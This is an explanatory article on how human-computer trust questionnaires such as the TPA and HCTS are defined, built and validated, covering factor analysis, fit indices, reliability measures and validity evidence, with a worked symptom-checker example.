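# Human-computer trust scales: how they are built and validated, and why they disagree about AI systems

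## What a trust questionnaire could be measuring

A human-computer trust scale is a questionnaire that measures how much people trust a computer system. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with short statements about the system, called items, such as "The system is reliable." Researchers then combine the ratings into one or more scores. Some of these scales are older than the artificial intelligence (AI) systems to which researchers now apply them. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA) in 2000. Its twelve items are about automation, meaning technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process. The Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS), by Gulati, Sousa and Lamas, dates from 2019. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications use questionnaires to measure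 trust in AI.

*The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) found no consensus on what trust in AI is. It also found that studies use related terms ("calibrated trust", "warranted trust", "reliance", "perceived trustworthiness") in different ways. Two research teams can therefore both report a result about trust even though they asked people about different things in their questionnaires.

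Suppose a woman wakes on a Sunday with abdominal pain and types her symptoms into an AI symptom checker, a program that lists likely causes and advises whether to see a doctor. It tells her to stay at home. She thinks the program is probably wrong, but the nearest clinic is closed until Monday and she has no way of reaching a doctor, so she stays at home. Someone who only watched her would record that she followed the advice, and could mistake this for trust. If they asked her instead, they would learn something different, and what they learned would depend on the question.

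### Two definitions

Most of the research goes back to one of two definitions. The older comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", because the first party expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews the research on people and automated machinery and defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

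Both definitions of trust involve vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, while Lee and See define it as what a person expects in a situation where they are vulnerable.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, drawing on a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On their reading, a willingness to be vulnerable is already an intention, and intentions have many causes besides trust, such as how busy people are or how confident they are of doing the job themselves. A researcher who measures the intention and calls it trust will confuse trust with these other causes. The gap between the two definitions may be narrower than this suggests, since Mayer and colleagues themselves call the willingness an attitude and insist that merely holding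 it involves no risk. The distinction still matters a good deal to anyone writing questionnaire items.

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, used four items that fit the older definition to survey workers at a small plastics manufacturer about their trust in top management. One item was that they would be willing to give management complete control over their future in the company, and another was about handing management a critical problem without being able to monitor what it did. The other two were reverse-scored, so agreement counted against trust. They were about wishing for a good way to keep an eye on management and wanting to deny it any influence over important issues. A similar item for the symptom checker might be "I would let this program decide whether I go to hospital, even if I could not check its reasoning".

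Lee and See wrote a review, not a questionnaire, but an item based on their definition would be closer to "This program will help me find out whether I need a doctor". The patient could agree with that item and reject the other. She might expect the program to be right nine times in ten and still refuse to let it decide, because the case it gets wrong could be appendicitis.

Lee and See's definition is the most common in research on trust in AI, according to Scharowski and colleagues, who adopted it partly because it does not limit the trusted party to one kind of system. The HCTS definition comes from Mayer and colleagues.

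### Constructs and items

On either definition, trust is a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from answers. People usually answer on a five- or seven-point rating scale. Mayer and Davis used five points, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and reversed the scores on items where agreement meant less trust, so that a 2 became a 4. Researchers prefer several items to one because other things besides the construct affect any single answer. A patient may misread "dependable", or take "I trust this program" to be about her data rather than her diagnosis. If the items are worded differently but measure the same construct, such errors tend to cancel out when the researcher averages the answers. Several items can also cover more of a broad idea than one could. Even four items may be too few. The workers' answers to the four trust items were only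 loosely consistent (a reliability of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect), which Mayer and Davis attributed mainly to the small number of items.

None of this guarantees that the items measure trust. Several other constructs are closely related to it, and the patient can be high on one and low on another.

### Where trust and its neighbours come apart

Propensity to trust is present before a person first uses a program. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a stable trait, a general willingness to trust others, which has most influence while a person knows nothing yet about the other party. Mayer and Davis measured it with statements about people at large, such as "Most adults are competent at their jobs". Readiness to trust machines seems to be related to this trait but distinct from it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports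 a correlation of about 0.45 in England between the propensity to trust people and the propensity to trust automation (1 would mean that the two always rise together), and weaker correlations in Germany and Singapore. In the HCTS, propensity has a narrower meaning, the readiness to trust one named technology. Under either meaning, two patients can give the same symptom checker different scores on the first day for reasons unrelated to the checker.

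A questionnaire could also be measuring perceived trustworthiness, which is the patient's opinion of the checker's qualities. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability (skills in a given domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles which that person accepts). Lee and See adapted the list for machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The patient may think the checker contains a lot of medical knowledge, that its makers mean well and that it handles her data properly. Mayer and colleagues treat such opinions as grounds for trust and "not trust per se".

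Whether a questionnaire can separate trust from its grounds is debatable. In the plastics firm, answers to the trust items correlated strongly but far from perfectly, at around 0.6, with answers about management's ability, benevolence and integrity. A statistical model that treated the four as separate fitted the answers better than one that merged them. When the company introduced a new appraisal system during the study, trust rose by about a third of a point among workers who had been through it and hardly at all among the others, while the effects on perceived ability, benevolence and integrity were not statistically significant. This is some evidence, though not strong, that trust can change independently of its grounds. The comparison involved only 79 workers, and the effects on benevolence and integrity only just missed significance.

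That evidence is also about bosses, not AI. For AI, Everett and colleagues think the line between judging a system's qualities and trusting it is difficult to draw and perhaps not worth drawing, because a person who says that ChatGPT is reliable is doing both. Scharowski and colleagues object that some questionnaires measure a system's capability and benevolence instead of trust, which adds to the confusion of terms. The disagreement matters for the TPA because its total score combines items about the system's qualities, such as "The system is reliable", with items about the person's trust, such as "I am confident in the system".

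The checker's actual trustworthiness depends on how it performs, such as how often its advice is right for people with her symptoms and how safely it fails. Asking the patient questions can't establish this. Everett and colleagues point out that people form impressions of competence and morality from very little information, and that they disagree even about how accurate the same system is. Developers also can't count on better engineering to raise trust. Studies of whether people trust a system more when they can see how it reached its output have given mixed results.

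Reliance is the patient's behavior. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A patient who does not trust the program may still rely on it and stay at home because the clinic is closed. Mayer and colleagues noted that a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate without trust. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find the effort greater than the benefit.

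Whether people act on their trust also depends on the risk they see. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person goes ahead only if their trust outweighs that risk, so a patient might follow the checker's advice about a headache but ignore it about chest pain, even with the same opinion of the checker. Questionnaires and records of behaviour can therefore lead to different conclusions, as in a cross-cultural study cited by Everett and colleagues. People said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by a similar amount after hearing from either.

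Finally, calibration is the match between the patient's trust and what the checker can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust when trust falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

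They added two refinements. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. If one symptom checker is far better than another and the patient trusts them almost equally, her resolution is poor. Specificity is whether she trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A checker might be good on rashes and bad on abdominal pain, so a patient who trusts "the program" as a whole will be wrong about one of them. Mayer and colleagues made a similar point about trust between people, writing that anyone asked whether they trust someone must also ask "trust them to do what?" Calibration is a relation between trust and capability, and a trust score measures only the trust. To find out whether the patient trusts the checker too much, researchers have to test the checker as well.

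### Whether people can trust technology at all

Some researchers would object that the patient cannot trust the checker, whatever she writes on a form. In *Trust Online*, Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000) started from the moral philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means accepting that they could show you ill will but not expecting them to. On that view, a person can trust only a being capable of good will, which requires consciousness and agency. They argued that no technology yet built could seriously be said to have either, and so "People trust people, not technology."

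They thought that talking about trust more loosely does harm. If a remote server fails and someone loses data, calling this technical failure a violation of trust leads people to look for moral remedies when they need a repair. They also considered a subtler view, that a system as complex as the internet creates an atmosphere of trust and so takes part in the relationship itself. They answered that people do read their surroundings for cues, but the cues are about their own vulnerability and the good will of other people.

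The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reached a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. *Designing Trust into Online Experiences* (Shneiderman, 2000) reserved "rely on" for objects and processes and "trust" for people and organisations, because only people and organisations can take responsibility and make up for a failure. If the symptom checker misses a case of appendicitis, the patient can seek compensation from the company that sells it, but not from the program itself.

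Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". They said that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Because the definition depends on perception, it can apply to the checker if the patient experiences the checker as something that acts and reacts towards her, whatever the checker is really like inside.

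The reply to Friedman and Shneiderman draws on evidence about how people treat machines. Since the 1990s, research under the heading "computers are social actors" has found that people apply social rules to them. In work that Lee and See describe, software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and software with milder phrasing to submissive ones, much as people take to others of similar temperament. The information-systems researcher Harrison McKnight and colleagues studied ordinary office software and found that people form trust in products such as Microsoft Excel, which has no voice or face. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants judged that it makes sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

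These findings do not refute Friedman and colleagues, who made a claim about what trust requires. A program does not gain good will because people speak of trusting it. Everett and colleagues also separate the two questions, arguing that the philosophers may be right that AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, but that it would still be worth knowing how far people treat it as if it could. That is probably enough for someone building a questionnaire, because the scale measures the user's attitude, which is real even if it is misplaced.

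Some evidence suggests that trust in machines differs from trust between people. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, although it was always the same controller. Participants' trust was more closely tied to their decision to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, it also mattered how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared, which did not seem to concern anyone dealing with the automatic controller. So a questionnaire that works for trust between people may not work the same way for trust in machines, even if every item still makes sense when "person" is changed to "machine".

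Items about intentions are the most exposed to this problem. Lee and See observe that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may also attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human traits such as speech. The HCTS includes a statement that the system will act in the respondent's best interest. If the patient's insurer supplies the symptom checker, and she suspects the insurer of wanting to keep people out of hospital, she will disagree with the statement, and the researcher will not know whether she was judging the program or the insurer.

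## How a scale is built and tested

Researchers can find some ambiguities of this kind by talking to people about the draft items before collecting any scores. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, describe a 16-item scale for lay people's trust in AI systems that assess health risks. They asked nine members of the public to explain in their own words what each item meant. One item was that the system "uses appropriate methods to get results". Some people took "appropriate" to mean ethical, some thought it meant whatever gets the job done, and others pictured the methods a human professional would use. Another item was about whether the system suited their "style", which most of them read as lifestyle, and one participant talked about yoga apps. In a survey, these people would have only ticked a number from 1 to 7, and researchers could not have told from the numbers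 that they had understood the items differently.

Interviews like these are one step in a fairly standard procedure. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides it into nine steps, and *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) into eighteen, but the order is much the same. Researchers define the construct, write more items than they need, and show them to experts and future users. They then look for factors in one sample, check them in another, and test reliability and validity. Larasati and colleagues went through nearly all of these steps and published their unfavorable results, so their scale is a good example.

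### From a definition to a draft

The definition determines which items belong. Boateng and colleagues warn that a scale can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or can also measure neighbouring constructs. A trust scale for the symptom checker with items only about accuracy would be too narrow for most definitions of trust. One with an item about how pleasant the program is to use might partly measure satisfaction.

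The definition also determines whether the questionnaire is a scale or an index, a distinction drawn by Stefana and colleagues. In a scale, the construct is assumed to cause the answers, so answers to different items should rise and fall together. In an index, the items together make up the construct and need not correlate. An index of how accessible a clinic is might combine price, distance and opening hours, and a cheap clinic can be far away. Trust researchers nearly always assume they are building a scale. That is plausible for items about confidence in a program, but less obviously right for items about its competence and its makers' good will, since a patient can be sure of one and doubt the other.

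Items can come from theory and earlier scales, or from the people who will answer them, and Boateng and colleagues recommend using both. Larasati and colleagues took six factors from earlier research: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, helpfulness, faith and personal attachment. They used helpfulness instead of benevolence because they thought technology has no intentions. They then gave a story about an AI system for early cancer assessment to 53 people online and to a focus group of eight. The online answers produced no new factors, but the focus group produced two: the credibility of the institutions that certify a system and the user's own control over decisions. Jian, Bisantz and Drury began the TPA with words that people associate with trust and distrust, which they then sorted statistically.

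Developers write spare items because many will fail. Boateng and colleagues suggest at least twice as many as the final scale needs, and Stefana and colleagues three or four times as many. Larasati and colleagues wrote 40 and kept 16. Seven experts in scale development, AI and medicine rated how well each item represented its factor. The share of experts who approve an item is its content validity index (CVI), but some of them might agree by luck, so the researchers also calculated a corrected value, kappa:

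κ = (CVI − P) / (1 − P)

Here P is the probability of that many approvals if every expert had tossed a coin. When six of the seven experts approved an item, the CVI was 0.857, P was 0.055 and kappa was 0.85, which counts as excellent. When four approved, kappa fell to 0.41. The experts judged whether each item matched the definition of its factor, so their ratings are not evidence that the eight factors together amount to trust.

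### Exploring the factors

The next step needs a few hundred respondents. Boateng and colleagues mention two common rules: ten people per item, or 200 to 300 people in total. They advise recruiting more if the budget allows, because other researchers can't reproduce the factors found in small samples.

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items. It treats each answer as partly due to a shared factor and partly to everything else that affects that item, such as its wording:

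answer to item i = λᵢ × factor + remainder

The number λ (lambda) is the item's loading. If answers and factors are in standard units and the item belongs to a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the item and that factor. An item with a loading of 0.8 shares 0.8², or 64%, of its variance with the factor. If two items have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation should be the product of their loadings, so items that load at 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

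In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let every item load on every factor and see which items go together. To decide how many factors to keep, they commonly use parallel analysis, in which they run the same calculation on random data and keep only the factors that account for more variance than the random factors do. Boateng and colleagues recommend keeping items with loadings of at least 0.40. An item with a loading of 0.30 shares only 9% of its variance with the factor. Researchers may also drop items that load on two factors.

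Factors found in one sample are a hypothesis, because they partly reflect the peculiarities of the people in it. The best practice is to test them on new people, but Boateng and colleagues complain that many developers skip this. Larasati and colleagues skipped the exploratory step instead, because they already had a hypothesis about which items belonged to which of their eight factors. That is legitimate, but they never found out whether an exploratory analysis might have grouped the answers into fewer factors. They also had only two items per factor, and Stefana and colleagues advise at least three.

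### Confirming them in another sample

In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), researchers state in advance which items belong to which factor and usually set all other loadings to zero. Software then finds the loadings and factor correlations that bring the model's predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, and the remaining gap is the misfit. McNeish and Wolf (2023) stress in *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs* that fit has nothing to do with how much variance a model explains. A model whose items correlate only weakly can fit perfectly if it predicts those correlations correctly.

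A factor with only three items can't be tested on its own, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three correlations. It can be tested if it has at least four items or if the model includes several factors.

The oldest measure of misfit is the chi-square (χ²) test, which checks whether the model reproduces the data exactly. In a large sample it rejects models for trivial errors, so researchers mostly report three other measures.

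| Measure | What it describes | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | Misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom | Below 0.06 |
| Standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | At most 0.08 |
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | Improvement over a baseline model in which no items correlate | At least 0.95 |

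Two of them come directly from chi-square. With N respondents and df degrees of freedom (the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the software has to estimate), the formulas are:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ² of the baseline − df of the baseline)

Larasati and colleagues tested their eight factors on 300 crowd workers who had each watched a two-minute video of a commercial health-assessment product. The model estimates 60 parameters from the 136 variances and covariances of the 16 items, which leaves 76 degrees of freedom. Chi-square was 124.2, so RMSEA was √[(124.2 − 76) / (76 × 299)], or 0.046. CFI was 0.987 and SRMR was 0.023, and the model passed on every measure.

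### The dispute over cut-offs

The criteria in the table come from a 1999 simulation study by Hu and Bentler, who proposed them more cautiously than most people now use them. They wrote of values "close to" 0.95, 0.08 and 0.06, recommended reading SRMR together with one other index, and noted that RMSEA rejects too many correct models when samples are small. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025) point out in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* that all of the simulated questionnaires had three factors and 15 items, and that Hu and Bentler themselves warned against applying the values too widely.

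Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, simulated about six million data sets to find the CFI value that would wrongly reject a correct model only 5% of the time. For six items with loadings of 0.40, answered by 200 people in a skewed pattern, the value was 0.813. With loadings of 0.80 and everything else unchanged, it was 0.979. Under a single fixed cutoff, a developer with weak items could therefore reject a correct model with a CFI of 0.90, and one with strong items could accept a wrong model with a CFI of 0.96.

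More worryingly for trust researchers, they also found that fit can look better as more items are modelled incorrectly. This happened in simulations where the factors were correlated and several items depended on two factors, but the fitted model allowed each item only one. The software compensated by overestimating the correlation between the factors, which was really 0.30 but was estimated at 0.54 when a third of the items were affected. Facets of trust are almost always correlated, so a good CFI is weak evidence that each item belongs to the factor its author assigned it to.

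The proposed remedy is to tailor the cut-offs to each study. A researcher simulates many data sets in which the model is true, with the same sample size and loadings as the real study, and records the fit values. The researcher then does the same with a model that is wrong by a chosen amount and picks the cut-off that best separates the two sets of fit values. McNeish and Wolf call these dynamic cut-offs. The 2025 paper adds a way to identify which fit index best separates right from wrong models in a given case. Few researchers use these methods yet.

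Comparing candidate models, such as one-factor and two-factor versions of the TPA, is safer than judging a single model on its own, as *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* points out. For a single model, the usual criteria are a reasonable first screen. A CFI of 0.94 instead of 0.95 means very little, but a CFI of 0.80 with strongly loading items means something is wrong.

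### Reliability, and what alpha leaves out

Reliability is about consistency, and researchers most often report Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)]

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the total becomes and the closer alpha gets to 1. For standardised items the formula depends only on their number and their average correlation r:

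α = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Boateng and colleagues give 0.70 as the commonly accepted minimum for alpha and 0.80 or more as preferable. A high alpha doesn't show that all the items measure one thing, though many papers treat it as if it does.

Suppose a trust questionnaire has twelve standardised items, six about a program's competence and six about its makers' intentions. Each item correlates at 0.6 with the others in its group and at 0.3 with those in the other group. There are 30 pairs within groups and 36 between them, so the average correlation is (30 × 0.6 + 36 × 0.3) / 66, or 0.436. Alpha is 12 × 0.436 / (1 + 11 × 0.436), or 0.90.

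The questionnaire measures two factors that correlate at only 0.5, so they share a quarter of their variance, yet its alpha of 0.90 would satisfy most reviewers. A patient who admires the program but suspects the insurer behind it would get the same middling total as one who has no strong view of either. Each group of six items also has an alpha of 0.90 on its own, so combining them does not make the total noticeably more consistent. The formula uses only the average correlation between items, not the pattern of correlations, so twelve items that all correlated at 0.436 would have given the same alpha.

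CFA does detect the pattern. A one-factor model fitted to these twelve items predicts a correlation of 0.436 for every pair, which is too low for 30 pairs and too high for the other 36. In a very large sample, its CFI would be about 0.69, its RMSEA 0.20 and its SRMR 0.14, all far outside the usual criteria. A model with two correlated factors would fit perfectly.

For the scale by Larasati and colleagues, alpha across all 16 items was 0.948, but a one-factor model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.836 and an RMSEA of 0.138. In *A Meta-Analysis of Construct Reliability Indices and Measurement Model Fit Metrics*, Peterson, Kim and Choi found almost no relationship between the reliability values and the fit values that studies reported. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a scale's structure from alpha alone.

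Alpha also doesn't measure consistency over time. To measure that, researchers give the same people the same questionnaire twice. Larasati and colleagues found a test-retest correlation of 0.74 between answers given 30 minutes to an hour apart, but people may remember their answers over such a short gap. Over a longer gap, their trust may change. A patient who has used a symptom checker for a month may have good reason to trust it more or less than before, which could lower the correlation even if the questionnaire is reliable.

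### Strong items and separate constructs

Once researchers have loadings from a CFA, they can calculate how well the items represent their factor. The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of the squared loadings:

AVE = (sum of λ²) / k

It is the share of the items' variance that the factor accounts for, and the usual minimum is 0.5. Below that, more of the variance comes from other things than from the construct. Composite reliability (CR) estimates the reliability of the total score:

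CR = (sum of λ)² / [(sum of λ)² + sum of (1 − λ²)]

The usual minimum is 0.7. Alpha assumes in effect that all items load equally, and CR does not.

If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the squared loadings are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. AVE is their mean, 1.49 / 3, or 0.497, which just fails. For CR, the loadings add up to 2.1, whose square is 4.41, and the unexplained variances add up to 1.51. CR is 4.41 / (4.41 + 1.51), or 0.745, which passes. The results differ because CR goes up as items are added and AVE does not.

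AVE is also used in the Fornell-Larcker test, named after the marketing researchers who proposed it in 1981, to check whether two constructs are distinct enough to be treated as separate. The square root of each construct's AVE should be larger than the correlation between the two, which means that each construct shares more variance with its own items than with the other construct. In the example, the square root of 0.497 is 0.705. If these three items measure trust, and trust correlates at 0.72 with perceived competence, the test fails, and the researcher can't claim on this evidence to have measured trust separately from competence.

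A newer alternative is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between items of different constructs by the average correlation between items of the same construct (strictly, the geometric mean of the two constructs' averages). For the twelve items above, it is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. Values above 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the author, suggest that the constructs are not distinct. Larasati and colleagues cite simulations in which HTMT had detection rates of 97 to 99%, compared with about 21% for the Fornell-Larcker test.

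Their own factors did badly on both tests. Perceived reliability and perceived helpfulness correlated at 0.94, while the square roots of their AVEs were 0.76 and 0.88, and their HTMT was 0.945. Five of the 28 pairs of factors had an HTMT above 0.85. The same eight-factor model had still fitted well, because a model can reproduce the correlations between items accurately by estimating a correlation near 1 between two of its factors. The overlap suggests that lay people who rate a health program after a short video do not distinguish between its reliability and its helpfulness, although researchers do.

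### Partial least squares

Gulati, Sousa and Lamas used partial least squares structural equation modelling (PLS-SEM) for the HCTS. Its results look like those of a CFA because it also produces loadings, AVE and CR, but it is a different method.

PLS-SEM first turns each construct into a weighted sum of its items. It uses these sums to predict one another along paths the researcher has drawn, for example from competence and benevolence to trust. Then it gives more weight to items that are more closely related to the neighbouring constructs, and repeats the process until the weights settle. Researchers judge the result mainly by the size of the paths and by R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors account for. PLS-SEM is a sensible way to find out which beliefs best predict whether patients say they trust a symptom checker. It also works with small samples and with indexes,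 whose items need not share a factor.

PLS-SEM is much less informative about whether the items form the scale their author intended. In its standard form, it does not test whether a common factor accounts for the correlations between items. Its loadings also have a different meaning. Each is the correlation between an item and a sum that includes that item, which makes the loading higher.

The three items from the earlier example can be used to calculate the size of the difference. Their factor loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 imply correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 between them. With equal weights, which are often close to what PLS-SEM arrives at, the items correlate at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78 with their own sum. AVE calculated from these figures is 0.66 instead of 0.497, and CR is 0.85 instead of 0.745. The correlation between trust and competence also falls, because the sums contain measurement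 error that a CFA would have removed. If the competence items are of the same quality as the trust items, it falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The square root of the new AVE is 0.81, well above this correlation, so the scale passes the Fornell-Larcker test.

So a scale can fail in a CFA and pass in PLS-SEM on the same data. A corrected version of the method, consistent PLS, adjusts for measurement error, so readers need to check which version a paper uses. A high R² does not prove that a scale is valid either, because competence will predict trust extremely well if the items for the two are near-duplicates.

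### Kinds of validity

Everything so far concerns how the items relate to each other. Validity also depends on how the scores relate to things outside the questionnaire.

Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. If patients fill in two trust questionnaires about the same symptom checker, those who score high on one should score high on the other. Many papers also use the term for an AVE above 0.5. This is a weaker claim because it concerns only whether the items within one questionnaire agree with each other.

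Discriminant validity, also called divergent validity, means that a score does not agree too closely with measures of something else. Larasati and colleagues compared their factors with people's general readiness to trust AI in healthcare and found HTMT values between 0.37 and 0.66, low enough to treat the two as different. Scharowski and colleagues used measures of mood in their study of the TPA. A trust score should be somewhat related to how enthusiastic or distressed people feel while watching an AI system at work, but a score that followed mood closely would be measuring mood instead of trust. No one can say exactly how high a correlation is too high. Situational trust, which depends on the circumstances of one encounter, should be related to general trust but distinct from it. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between situational trust and the TPA's trust items,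 which could mean either that the two measures converge as they should or that they are not distinct enough.

Criterion validity is the relationship between a score and some outcome that matters in its own right. It is concurrent if researchers measure both at about the same time, and predictive if they measure the outcome later. For the symptom checker, an obvious criterion is whether patients follow its advice the next time they fall ill. Concurrent validity ideally requires a gold standard, and trust in AI has none. Larasati and colleagues instead used a single direct question about trust, and their eight factors correlated with it at 0.58 to 0.85. These correlations are somewhat reassuring, but a person who has just rated a program on sixteen items will probably rate it much the same on a seventeenth.

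They also tested what they called predictive validity by using all 16 items together to predict the answer to the same question. They concluded that the data did not support predictive validity, because only three items were statistically significant predictors. That conclusion was probably too harsh. When items correlate this strongly, a regression can't separate their effects, and most will be nonsignificant individually even if the total score predicts well. But even a successful test would not have shown predictive validity, because the outcome was another answer in the same survey, not something that happened later.

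A scale has known-groups validity if it separates groups that ought to differ. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with two pairs of videos. In one pair, an automated car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. In the other, a chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The 1,485 participants gave the failing systems much lower trust scores. Scharowski and colleagues classed this as criterion validity, while Boateng and colleagues put known groups under construct validity, but the difference in label matters little. A scale that failed this test would be useless, but passing it is only weak evidence that the scale measures trust, because a questionnaire about liking or perceived intelligence would very likely have separated the same videos. A harder and more useful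 test would use smaller differences, such as a symptom checker that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time.

### Why "validated" needs a setting

The American testing standards, which Larasati and colleagues quote, define validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores" that a proposed use requires. Evidence of validity therefore supports a particular interpretation of a scale's scores, for certain people and for a certain purpose. Researchers often write that they used "a validated trust scale", which wrongly implies that validity is a fixed property of the questionnaire. Boateng and colleagues also describe validation as an ongoing process, which runs from defining the construct to testing how it relates to other constructs.

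The evidence a scale needs depends on how it will be used. A hospital that wants to know which of two symptom checkers its patients trust more needs scores that distinguish the two programs and items that work the same way for both (measurement invariance). If it wants to find patients who are likely to ignore urgent advice, it needs evidence that scores predict what individuals do. A good factor structure does not provide the evidence needed for either use.

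The choice of participants also matters. *Scale development*, a 2017 review of published scale-development studies, found that the limitation developers most often reported in their own work was a homogeneous or convenience sample, which 67 studies mentioned. Trust scales have this limitation too. Larasati and colleagues recruited their 300 respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and Scharowski and colleagues recruited American residents from a similar platform. These people judged a system in a video and had nothing at stake.

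Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications on trust in AI, researchers change the items of the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They advise checking a scale again after any such change, because the term used for a technology affects how people rate it. They did this themselves when they put "AI" into the TPA. For studies too small for a factor analysis, they suggest publishing the data so that others can pool them.

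Researchers often have to judge how widely a result applies. None of the people Larasati and colleagues interviewed about the draft items had used a medical AI system, so they explained their answers by talking about Google Maps, Google Translate and Instagram's recommendations. The researchers thought this suggested the scale might work for AI systems in general. It could equally mean that they learned little from the interviews about how patients would understand the items after a program had advised them on their own symptoms.

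## The Human-Computer Trust Scale

*Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale* (Gulati, Sousa and Lamas, 2019) introduced the Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS) with two studies. It used imagined future technologies to find out what trust depends on, which was possible because people can rate their trust in a system they have never used, even one that nobody has built.

The current version consists of nine statements about a named technology. Two are about its competence, three about its benevolence and two about the risk of using it. The remaining two are about structural assurance, the belief that laws and other safeguards protect the user. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, most of these statements describe grounds for trust rather than trust itself. They make up the scale partly because of theory and partly because they were retained after a series of surveys.

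### From seven qualities to three

The HCTS began as a theory about people who deal with each other through computers. In *A Model for Human-Computer Trust* (2014), Sousa, Lamas and Dias proposed a framework for studying how trust affects the way people interact and share knowledge online. In *Value creation through trust in technological-mediated social participation*, they later recommended the model to designers of online services for social participation. In the model, trust depends on seven qualities, which they drew from a review of the trust literature, design sessions with users and existing "technology acceptance" models. Those models explain why people take up new software largely by how useful and easy to use they find it.

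In *Modelling Trust*, Gulati, Sousa and Lamas (2017) were the first to test how well the seven qualities predict trust in a computer system itself. They studied Estonia's internet voting service. Estonians use digital services a great deal, but their trust in this one was low, and researchers had reported software bugs and deficiencies in how it was audited. The table gives the result for each quality.

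| Quality | Definition in the 2017 study | Significant predictor of trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Users' belief that they can carry out tasks with technology | No |
| Willingness | Users' weighing of the risks and benefits of using the system | No |
| Competence | The system is easy to use and does its tasks accurately | Yes |
| Benevolence | The system acts in the user's interest, and its other users share similar values | Yes |
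| Predictability | The system behaves consistently enough for users to forecast what it will do | No |
| Honesty | The system is sincere and keeps its promises | Yes |
| Reciprocity | Users feel part of a group whose members give and take | No |

The researchers took their items from older questionnaires about online shopping, computer skills and knowledge sharing. Between April 2016 and January 2017 they collected 227 responses, and they used PLS-SEM to analyse the 207 from people who had voted online before. After looking at the loadings, they dropped 20 items and kept 22, including those about trust itself. The seven qualities together accounted for 77% of the variance in trust (R² = 0.768).

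That figure is probably a little optimistic, because Gulati and colleagues chose the items and tested the model on the same people. A more serious problem is that the seven qualities overlapped. They checked for this with the variance inflation factor, which is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one quality's variance that the other six account for. The factor was 3.95 for competence, so the other six accounted for about 75% of its variance. For predictability it was 2.73, or about 63%. Both factors are below the usual limit of 5, but when predictors share this much variance, a sample of 207 may be too small to show which of them matter. A quality can then fail to reach significance even if people do base their trust on it.

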